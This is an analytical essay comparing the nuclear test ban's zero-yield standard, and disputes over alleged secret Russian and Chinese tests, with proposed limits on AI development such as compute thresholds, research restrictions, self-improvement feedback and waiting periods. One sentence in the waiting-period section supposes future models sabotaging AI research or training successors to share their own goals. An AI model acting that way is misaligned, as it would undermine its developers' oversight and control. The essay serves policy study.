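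Some independent experts proposed measuring the remains of an experiment months or years later. Kimball reports that gamma rays from the debris could reveal how much nuclear energy the experiment released. Fission leaves radioactive products behind, and a supercritical test usually causes far more fission than a subcritical one, so an inspector could detect most tests worth hiding but could miss a reaction that only just passed criticality. In late 2023 NNSA was still studying how an outsider could take either kind of measurement without learning classified information.

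In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, said in Vienna that the agency was open to developing a system of "reciprocal observation with radiation detection equipment" at subcritical experiments. This would not require the treaty to be in force, but each country would have to let a rival's instruments near some of its most secret work. By early 2024 no talks had begun. The Arms Control Association and other campaigners had proposed similar measures in 2005, when some governments dismissed them as premature.

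## The allegations against Russia and China

The United States has accused Russia since 2019, and China since February 2026, of secretly carrying out small nuclear explosions. Both governments deny it. American officials have published intelligence judgements about Russia without dates or yields, and some Russian weapons scientists have talked openly about experiments that a zero-yield standard would ban. In China's case, American officials have named the day and minute of an alleged explosion, so outside seismologists can examine the same signal.

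### A false alarm and some frank remarks

On 16 August 1997, eleven months after Russia signed the test ban, seismometers recorded a small shock near Novaya Zemlya. Ralph Alewine, the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear treaty programmes, said it had "explosive characteristics" and had occurred near the Russian test range. Seismologists later placed it under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, and judged it an earthquake. Schneider still lists Alewine's remark among the signs of Russian testing, without mentioning the later finding. The episode is a reason for caution about any faint signal that looks like an explosion and seems to come from near a test site.

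Schneider's better evidence is what Russian officials said themselves. In April 1999 Viktor Mikhaylov, who had been Russia's atomic energy minister, announced that Russia would conduct "so-called test-site hydronuclear experiments" with practically no release of nuclear energy. He and other officials argued that the test ban allowed such work, according to declassified CIA reports from the period. According to one of those reports, hydronuclear experiments are "far more useful for Russian weapons development" than subcritical ones. In 2003 the director of the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk reportedly told his hosts at Livermore that Russia was conducting hydronuclear experiments at yields too low to detect.

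Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A book by Russian weapon designers mentions "numerous" hydrodynamic and hydronuclear experiments at Novaya Zemlya since 1994, but it may partly refer to experiments done before the treaty existed. Vladimir Belous, a retired Russian general, has described a series there in 1994 and 1995 with a total yield of ten kilograms of TNT. The word "hydronuclear" is also imprecise, since some of the American experiments given that name between 1958 and 1961 stayed subcritical. The Chelyabinsk director's reported remark is harder to discount, because he was speaking seven years after Russia signed the treaty.

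Schneider also points to Russian press reports of a new warhead that weighs about 100 kilograms and yields about 100 kilotons. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, puts the best comparable Soviet designs at 110 to 130 kilograms, with yields of 50 and 75 kilotons. Schneider thinks Russia could not have made this improvement without testing, while Podvig thinks it easily could have. Even if Schneider is right, the warhead is poor evidence of hydronuclear tests. By the National Research Council's reckoning, it would have needed much larger tests, which monitors would probably have detected.

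### What Washington has said about Russia since 2019

American intelligence analysts disagreed about Russian testing for years before the government took a public position. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that some of them had concluded Russia was lying about it. A congressional commission on nuclear strategy wrote in 2009 that Russia and possibly China were apparently conducting low-yield tests.

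The first formal accusation came on 29 May 2019 from Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In a prepared speech, he said that Russia "probably is not adhering to its nuclear testing moratorium" as the zero-yield standard requires. When a reporter asked whether Russia was exceeding zero yield, Ashley answered, according to the Arms Control Association, that "they have the capability to do it the way they are set up". That is a much weaker claim, since almost any state with plutonium, explosives and a tunnel has the capability. In mid-June the DIA dropped the "probably" and stated that the US government had assessed that Russia had conducted tests that created nuclear yield.

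Since then the main public source has been the State Department's annual report on compliance with arms control agreements. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), the intelligence agencies must agree to the report, and the State Department consults the military and the Energy Department. The accusation is therefore the considered view of a government. The Congressional Research Service says the finding since 2019 has been that Russia had previously conducted nuclear weapons experiments with more than zero yield.

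The wording has changed from year to year. The 2020 edition stated that Russia had conducted experiments "that have created nuclear yield", but that the United States did not know "how many, if any," supercritical experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. The report therefore accused Russia of conducting such experiments at some time, but not necessarily in 2019. It also raised the possibility that nuclear energy was escaping from the canister around the device, which might have obliged Russia to notify the United States under the 1974 treaty on underground tests. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the 2020 edition as a whole offered little evidence for its charges.

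In 2022, under President Biden, the department wrote that some Russian activities since 1996 "have demonstrated a failure to adhere to the zero-yield standard", and referred readers with clearance to a classified annex. It also assessed that the Russian experiments had helped to improve weapon designs whether or not they were consistent with zero yield, which implies that permitted work can improve weapons too. In the milder 2024 edition, the department cited a lack of transparency and "previously identified adherence issues", and said the United States remained concerned about both Russia and China. The April 2025 edition repeated the charge against Russia and named no Chinese test, according to the defence news site TWZ in *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

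The Arms Control Association objects that no report after 2021 clarified the original accusation. The objection is fair about dates, yields and methods, which the public text has never given. But the Biden administration repeated the accusation, and this is probably the best public evidence that it has some substance. Biden's officials supported the test ban, wanted no excuse to resume testing, and had access to the secret evidence.

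Officials have since dropped most of their qualifications without presenting new evidence. In November 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the CIA had confirmed to him its assessment that both Russia and China had conducted supercritical tests. He added that the tests were "not historic" and were part of the two countries' modernisation programmes.

### Russia's denials and its withdrawal of ratification

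Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, called the 2019 accusation "a crude provocation" and pointed out that the United States had never ratified the treaty. In February 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that neither Russia nor China "has conducted any nuclear tests", according to torre.news' *US ramps up nuclear claims against China*. Schneider reports that Russia's internal definition of a nuclear test apparently starts at a yield of one ton. If so, the spokesman's denial could be true by that definition even if Russia is doing what Washington alleges.

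Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023 but remains a signatory, which gives it the same legal standing as the United States and China. Signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force, and in September 2016 all five established nuclear powers declared that any nuclear test explosion would defeat this treaty's purpose. The revocation therefore did not free Russia to test. It is also weak evidence of secret experiments, because a government already hiding them would have gained nothing from drawing attention to the subject.

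### The charge against China

American worries about Lop Nur, China's test site in the western desert, began well before the accusation. The State Department's August 2019 report said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". That phrase covers permitted subcritical work as well as banned explosions, and the report did not accuse China of a violation. The 2020 edition added that China had often blocked data from the monitoring stations on its territory, sometimes for as long as a year. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that China might be secretly conducting very small tests. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes that the State Department's report did not quite say that. The Pentagon also thought China might be preparing to operate Lop Nur year-round, and in 2023 satellite images showed new drilling there.

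On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired, the United States directly accused China of secret nuclear tests. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had hidden them by decoupling, which means muffling explosions in underground chambers. He also said that China's military hid the tests because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". The American delegation later circulated the speech as DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*.

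DiNanno used the figure "in the hundreds of tons" for tests that China was preparing, though many readers attached it to the 2020 test. He gave no yield for the 2020 test. His phrase "designated yields" suggests that the Americans had learned of a plan, because a seismometer can measure only explosions that have happened. CNN reported, citing a former senior official, that information about the 2020 test had been declassified, but the US government has published very little of it.

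Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute in Washington that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, roughly 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich time. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion", WBHM reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

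### What the seismic record shows

The treaty organisation has issued two statements about that day. On 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had detected two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, at 9:18. Both were far below the yield of about 500 tons at which the organisation says it can identify a nuclear test, so "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

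The two statements don't contradict each other, but the first sounded more reassuring than the data allowed, and China used it to defend itself. On 11 February Li Song, its ambassador in Vienna, argued that the CTBTO's finding "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The finding cannot demonstrate that, because the monitoring network cannot identify the cause of such a small event. The CTBTO had encouraged the misunderstanding in October 2025, when its head said in a CTBTO statement (2025) that the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet".

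NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors earthquakes and nuclear tests, analyzed the signal independently. Liang (2026) quotes its findings in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The signal had the mix of waves expected from an explosion, but earthquakes can look the same, especially in data from a single good station. NORSAR also could not locate the source precisely, and concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

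The CTBTO's coordinates place both events more than 100 kilometres from the test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). This seems to weaken the American case, but the coordinates are rough. At a distance of 720 kilometres, an error of eight degrees in the direction of the incoming wave would move the estimated source by about 100 kilometres. Yeaw described a single explosion, but the CTBTO recorded two events. American officials have not publicly explained the difference.

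The magnitude is compatible with the accusation. With the formula that the National Research Council uses for small events, an ordinary underground explosion of magnitude 2.75 has a yield *Y*, in kilotons, given by

log₁₀ *Y* = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.70,

or about 20 tons. If a chamber in hard rock had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been between

20 × 20 = 400 tons and 40 × 20 = 800 tons.

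So a muffled test in the hundreds of tons could have produced this signal, but so could an ordinary chemical explosion. The United States set off 16 tons of chemical explosives in Nevada in 2023, and by the same formula a tightly packed explosion of that size would have a magnitude of about 2.65. Earthquakes of this size are also very common. By the tenfold rule, the world has nearly 400 above magnitude 2.75 every day.

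Other methods have not settled the matter. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence for or against the accusation in satellite images. It also searched public earthquake catalogues and found no event at the test site on that date. The catalogues did list a magnitude 4.1 earthquake later that day, about 200 kilometres away and ten kilometres deep, which at least shows that natural earthquakes occur in the region.

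SWP (2026), a German institute that advises the government in Berlin, also finds the seismic evidence inconclusive but urges Germany to take seriously the possibility that China broke the ban more than once. One of its reasons is that Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation. China has indeed explained little. According to ThePrint, its ambassador in Geneva did not address the charge directly on the day it was made and objected to "false narratives" about a Chinese nuclear threat. The foreign ministry later called the accusation a fabricated pretext for American testing. China's failure to publish records from its own seismic stations is a reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence of a test because China is secretive about nearly everything to do with its nuclear weapons.

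### Cheating, a different zero, or permitted work

Both countries may simply be cheating. For Russia, the evidence is the American finding, which a new administration maintained, and the Chelyabinsk director's remark about undetectable yields. There is also a Soviet precedent. Boris Litvinov, for decades the chief weapon designer at Chelyabinsk, reportedly told an American counterpart that Soviet teams had set off hydronuclear devices in shallow trenches and bulldozed earth over them, although the 1963 treaty banned tests in the open air. "We thought, who is ever going to go out there?" he said. For China, the evidence would be the chamber. A large cavity in granite has to be dug deliberately, and a government that muffled a nuclear explosion would find it hard to argue that it thought the test was allowed. But the seismic data cannot show that a chamber existed, and the United States has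 not published any other evidence it may have.

A different reading of "zero" fits the Russian evidence better than it fits the charge against China. Russia wanted to allow explosions of up to ten tons until late in the negotiations, the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and Mikhaylov argued publicly that hydronuclear work was compatible with the ban. Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College told the American public radio network NPR that Russia and China may both believe small chain reactions are allowed as long as the explosion isn't too big. But Russia formally gave up any threshold in May 1996 and has since described the ban as covering explosions "whatever the yield". Its weapons scientists may have kept their own interpretation of the treaty after its diplomats agreed to drop the threshold.

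No plausible reading of the zero-yield standard would permit China to conduct a muffled test of several hundred tons. But a different reading could explain smaller tests, which are also part of the allegation. According to UNITED24 Media, the *Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very-low-yield tests at Lop Nur. It is unclear how that series relates to the June 2020 event.

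The remaining possibility is that Western analysts have misread permitted work. Both countries run experiments at their old test sites, and from above, a tunnel for subcritical experiments looks much like one for hydronuclear experiments. Ashley's answer about how the Russians "are set up" seems to be an inference from equipment, while the 2019 wording about Chinese "tests or experiments" seems to be an inference from activity. Russian and Chinese analysts would find the Nevada site just as suspicious. American officials said in December 2024 that their next subcritical experiment would take place in April 2025, but the acting head of NNSA did not comment when ExchangeMonitor (2025) asked whether it had happened.

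For Russia, the public record fits best with very small supercritical experiments, at least around 2000, that the weapons laboratories considered legitimate or defensible. There is little public evidence on whether these experiments have continued. For China, the record does not strongly favour any of the three explanations. The evidence that would settle both cases is secret. Outsiders do not know the dates and yields of the alleged Russian tests, what is in the classified annex, how the Americans learned of China's "designated yields", or what either country was doing underground at the time.

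### The order to test "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, hours before meeting China's president, President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. He said the process would begin immediately. The instruction was odd, since the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear explosive tests. Russia had just announced tests of a cruise missile and a torpedo, both nuclear-powered, and Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, at first guessed that the president meant tests of American missiles.

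His colleagues gave differing signals about what he meant. Vice President Vance said that the arsenal worked properly but that "sometimes you've got to test it". Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, called "resuming testing" responsible. On 2 November Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the president meant "systems tests", which were "not nuclear explosions" but "what we call noncritical explosions". Such tests would check whether the other parts of a weapon squeeze its core into the right shape. By Wright's account, the order covered the kind of experiments the United States was already doing. But in a television interview broadcast the same day, Trump said Russia and China were testing secretly and that he didn't want to lead "the only country that doesn't test".

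Schneider dismisses Wright's version as an attempt by officials to walk back a presidential decision. DiNanno's February speech partly supports him, because in it DiNanno explained "equal basis" as a reference to Russian and Chinese tests with a nuclear yield. If "equal basis" means doing what the United States says Russia and China do, the order would allow small supercritical experiments, which would break the same standard the United States accuses them of breaking. According to Space War, Yeaw also indicated that month that Trump had been serious about returning to testing.

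American law would not prevent the president from resuming underground nuclear tests. The 1992 moratorium statute barred them after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", and India met that condition in 1998. Since then, the United States has refrained from testing as a matter of presidential policy.

In response, Vladimir Putin publicly ordered his military to develop options for resuming tests. His spokesman said Russia would keep to its moratorium but would follow if the United States tested, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts. China reaffirmed its own moratorium. On 31 October 2025 a UN committee voted 174 to 1, with four abstentions, for a resolution supporting the test ban. The United States cast the only vote against, for the first time, and explained that it was not currently pursuing ratification.

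The United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion by early December 2026. This does not prove that Wright's interpretation prevailed, because the Arms Control Association estimates that even a simple demonstration would take at least 18 months to prepare. Eighteen months from Trump's post is the end of April 2027. A test with full instruments could take three years and cost several hundred million dollars. Hydronuclear tests would also require costly changes to the Nevada tunnels.

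Pressure to resume testing has continued. In November 2026 Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, called for tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack (Bolt, 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*). Laboratory checks on old warheads cannot fully answer that argument, because it concerns what a nuclear explosion would do to other technology.

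### Suspicion without a judge

No institution could decide who was right. The CTBTO leaves that judgement to governments, and its inspectors cannot visit Lop Nur or Novaya Zemlya until the treaty enters into force. Only those inspectors could properly investigate the US accusation, yet the United States voted against a resolution calling for the treaty to enter into force.

Delay made the Chinese case even harder to verify. Inspectors look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from an underground explosion hit the surrounding rock. Half of it decays every 35 days. The United States announced the allegation more than five and a half years after the alleged test, when practically none of the gas would have been left. Longer-lived traces would survive deep underground, but inspectors would have to know where to drill.

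Yet the moratorium has held among the states that signed the test ban, and the only three countries that have tested openly since then never signed it. One of them, North Korea, has not tested since 2017, although the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that its test site was available for a seventh explosion. The accusations probably did less damage than they might have because each of the large powers had more to lose from open testing than from a rival's very small experiments, and because Russia had made clear that it would test if the United States did. Permitted work also helped, because when a president demanded tests, his energy secretary could point to experiments that the ban already allowed.

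The United States has meanwhile looked for ways to learn more. In May 2026 it proposed working groups among the five established nuclear powers, according to the Congressional Research Service. By October it was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

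## Where the line could be drawn for AI

An AI rule modelled on the test ban needs an equivalent of *k* = 1. Plutonium's behaviour changes at that line, and experimenters can measure which side they are on and avoid crossing it by accident.

Proposals for limiting AI draw the line by the size of a training run, the kind of research, whether AI is used to improve AI, or the purpose of the work. Nobody seems to have designed these limits as AI versions of the test ban's zero-yield standard, so most of the comparison is inference.

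### The size of a training run

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the most detailed limits on training. One version is in a paper by Scher and colleagues, and the other is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the website version, Article IV does not restrict training runs below 10²² FLOP. A developer must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency before starting, and let the agency see the code and data. The article bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

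The limit for post-training, the further training that developers give an existing model, is lower than the main limit, at 10²³ FLOP. It is lower because 50 to 100 models were already above the main limit by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty could not stop people from running these models, but it might stop them from making large changes to them.

Developers can estimate the size of a run in advance with a common rule of thumb:

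FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training text therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹¹) = 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Status under the draft |
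|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10²¹ | Free |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Reported and open to monitoring |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

The first two models are almost the same size, but the second is trained on 75 times as much text. The third uses about six times the compute the limit allows, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same formula, the post-training limit would let a developer train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens.

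Training size is easy for a developer to measure, and a limit on it is hard to exceed by accident, because a training run doesn't speed up by itself. The draft's free zone is also large enough for amateurs. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach 10²² FLOP and almost two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments could still argue about whether to count, for example, the computing that a developer uses to generate training examples, but a definition could settle that.

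The 10²⁴ FLOP limit does not correspond to any particular change in models' abilities, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict these before training, so they use training compute as a proxy and set the limit below the level where they expect danger. As a precedent, they cite the 1974 cap on underground nuclear tests. But the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s showed that once a threshold can be above zero, each state wants the number that suits it. For AI, a country with better algorithms would lose less from a low limit than a country with more chips.

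### How better algorithms erode the limit

The same amount of computing also produces a better model every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three annually. If that continues, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years will be worth nine times as much as one today. The time until a free run of 10²² FLOP can match today's largest legal run is *n* years, where

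3ⁿ = 100, so *n* = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2.

So in a little over four years, anyone could, without telling anybody, train a model that would be at the edge of the ban today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates of the annual gain, from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models to tenfold for all improvements combined. At the lower rate, reaching that point would take about eleven years, and at the higher rate only two. The paper also reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

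Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2. The draft allows a treaty body to lower the limits after such a jump, but the body would have to notice the jump first. The line at *k* = 1 does not need to be updated, because plutonium still behaves as it did in 1996.

### The draft's exceptions

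*Article IV* also has a kind of safety exemption. The treaty's Executive Council may authorise exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's director considers safe. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the reporting band.

Scher and colleagues have a stricter version for suspicious rivals. Either the United States or China can veto any exception. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whereas in the website version, 30 days without a reply counts as approval unless the agency asks for more time.

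Stewardship has a much stronger legal position than AI safety research would have under the MIRI draft. The test ban permits everything that isn't a nuclear explosion, so the United States doesn't need Russia's consent for a subcritical experiment. Under the draft, a large safety experiment is illegal until the council agrees to it. The draft's wording may also be too narrow. A safety evaluation usually means testing a finished model, so a team that wanted to train a large model to study how its goals develop might not qualify.

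### The kind of research

A limit on computing will not last if algorithms keep improving, so the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the limit meaningful. In the website version, Article VIII restricts research on better methods of creating frontier models, training spread over many sites or ordinary computers, and AI approaches other than machine learning. It also restricts research on better AI chips and better ways of making them.

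An office of the treaty agency would classify all such work as either "Controlled" or "Banned". Governments would have to monitor controlled research, open it to the office for review, and prevent banned research. Nobody would be allowed to fund, teach or publish banned research. The office could move the boundary as conditions change, so a laboratory could not be sure that a permitted project would still be legal a year later.

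The main objection is that alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, cannot be cleanly separated from these categories. In the draft, Scher and colleagues define the methods used to create frontier models to include the choice of data, training algorithms and post-training, but not techniques such as prompting that leave the parameters unchanged. Alignment researchers routinely work on training algorithms and post-training.

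Training a model to admit when it doesn't know something would make it both safer and more useful. *Article VIII* restricts methods that "would improve model capabilities", so it would probably cover this training. Scher and colleagues' version restricts only methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing required. That would allow most alignment work, though officials would have to decide what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean.

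Even this narrower version would limit alignment research, because training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Researchers could try a new alignment method only on small models until officials approved it. Research that examines a finished model without changing it is easier to exempt, but its findings may still help someone design a better model.

Researchers can measure whether a technique improves capabilities by training one model with it and one without. But they learn the answer only after doing the research, whereas a physicist can calculate *k* before assembling the plutonium. Accidents are therefore likely, and the draft provides for them by requiring governments to set up secure systems for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" that fall under the restrictions.

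The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a way to avoid judging what counts as safety research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that American companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety, leaving at most 5 percent for anything else. Auditors would check that companies published all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company would gain little by hiding capability research there, since its competitors could read it. The proposal is clever because publication is easy to observe, but if safety work accidentally produced a real advance in capabilities, that advance would spread to everyone.

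A later proposal from the same group, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of computing that goes to capabilities research and count safety research separately. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. The cap would also give companies a strong incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety research.

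### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

AI models now do some of the research that leads to their successors, and this feedback is the closest match to criticality. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

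Suppose researchers improve a model by one unit on some scale of ability. The better model helps them find a further improvement of *r* units, which leads to another of *r*² units, and so on. As with the fissions in a subcritical assembly, the total improvement is 1/(1 − *r*) units if *r* is less than 1. An *r* of 0.5 doubles the original improvement and an *r* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If *r* stays above 1, the total grows without limit.

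Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out a fuller version. The ratio there divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further discoveries get harder, and it counts only the benefits that make it through testing and into the next model. For example, a gain in ability might be able to raise research productivity by 30 percent, with half of that benefit surviving. If the same gain makes the next discoveries 20 percent harder, then

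*r* = (0.5 × 0.3)/0.2 = 0.75.

In Burtsev's model, small gains fade from one generation to the next when the ratio *r* is below 1 and compound when it is above 1. Crossing 1 does not depend on reaching any particular level of ability. The ratio may also fall below 1 again if discoveries become too hard, much as a bomb ends its own chain reaction by blowing apart. If the model is roughly right, *r* = 1 marks a real change, unlike 10²⁴ FLOP.

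Keeping *r* below 1 would be much less reassuring than keeping *k* below 1. A subcritical experiment starts with so few fissions that it releases negligible energy even when *k* is very close to 1. AI research already has thousands of skilled people and enormous budgets, so multiplying its progress by ten could be dangerous. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *r* never rises above about 0.2, yet the feedback brings superintelligence forward from 96 years away to 74. The scenario's numbers are illustrative, not a forecast, but the effect does not require *r* to be close to 1.

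A rule based on *r* would also have to account for how laboratories affect each other. Suppose two laboratories each have an *r* of 0.7, and a one-unit gain at either also produces a gain of 0.4 at the other, through published papers or staff who change jobs. If both improve by one unit, each then gains another 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units, so progress compounds even though neither laboratory is past the line on its own. Burtsev proves a general version of this result. Two rival countries could therefore each stay within a limit on *r* and still exceed it together. Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they store plutonium, because two subcritical pieces can become supercritical if they are too close together.

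### Why *r* is hard to measure

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the feedback. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if a one-point rise on a standard index of AI ability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual effect has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Dividing 9 by 15 gives an *r* of about 0.6.

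That figure depends heavily on uncertain inputs. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year and the other inputs stay the same, *r* falls to about 0.2. If it grows tenfold, *r* rises to about 1.2, which is past the line. Research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. But companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on this work, so outsiders cannot correct the estimate.

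It is also hard to tell how much AI helps a researcher. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this increase implies more than a doubling of a researcher's output. Some colleagues at METR disagree. METR also tested AI's effect directly by randomly forbidding developers to use it on some of their tasks. METR (2026) found that some developers were less likely to finish the tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. It concluded that its estimate was probably a poor guide to AI's real effect.

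Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the extent to which AI research is automated, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Access to non-public material does not necessarily solve the problem. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim, even though METR had seen non-public material.

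Burtsev adds that a laboratory just past *r* = 1 may at first seem to be just making good progress. One breakthrough, or a better way of using AI-written code, could push it past that point without anyone noticing. So *r* = 1 is the best candidate for a natural line, but for now it would make a poor legal limit, because a laboratory that wanted to comply could not tell whether it had.

### Making new models wait

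Since nobody can measure *r* well enough, some proposals restrict which models may do AI research. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlines possible American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November. Under one of its principles, a company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

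Amodei compares the wait to a control rod. In a reactor, control rods absorb neutrons and so lower *k*. A wait mostly makes each cycle of improvement take longer, which in Burtsev's model slows growth without changing whether *r* is above 1. When research is very fast, the model gives the time in which the extra gains double as

(length of a cycle) × ln 2/ln *r*.

With an *r* of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, they double about every 10 months. Adding two months to each cycle lengthens the doubling time to about 14 months but does not stop the growth.

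The real delay might be shorter, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

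The AI Futures Project had already suggested a longer wait in August. Under its proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, "perhaps 9 months". Lifland and colleagues offered this as a best guess for regulation within the United States, not as a treaty limit. They argue that the wait would also delay when models become able to sabotage AI research or train their successors to share their own goals.

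Recent trends give a rough idea of how much these waits would hold back. Computing for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these trends increase effective computing about 13.5-fold a year. At that pace, the newest model would have about seven times the effective computing of a model nine months old, 1.5 to 1.9 times that of one 60 to 90 days old, and about 10 percent more than one 14 days old.

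This rule is easier to apply than one based on *r*, because companies can record when a model finished training and block its use for research until the wait is over. Accidental violations should also be rare. But there is no natural threshold at 60 days, or at 90 or 270. It may also be unclear when the wait starts if a developer keeps updating the same model, and Amodei's version requires someone to decide which improvements are significant.

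Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise not to use each new frontier model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" in that period. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security teams can use the model straight away. This small safety exemption is already in use, and whether it applies depends on what the research is "aimed at".

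### The purpose of the work

Two arms treaties already permit or ban work according to its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A government may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows toxic chemicals for industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. AI safety research is more like this protective work than like stewardship, which keeps nuclear weapons in working order.

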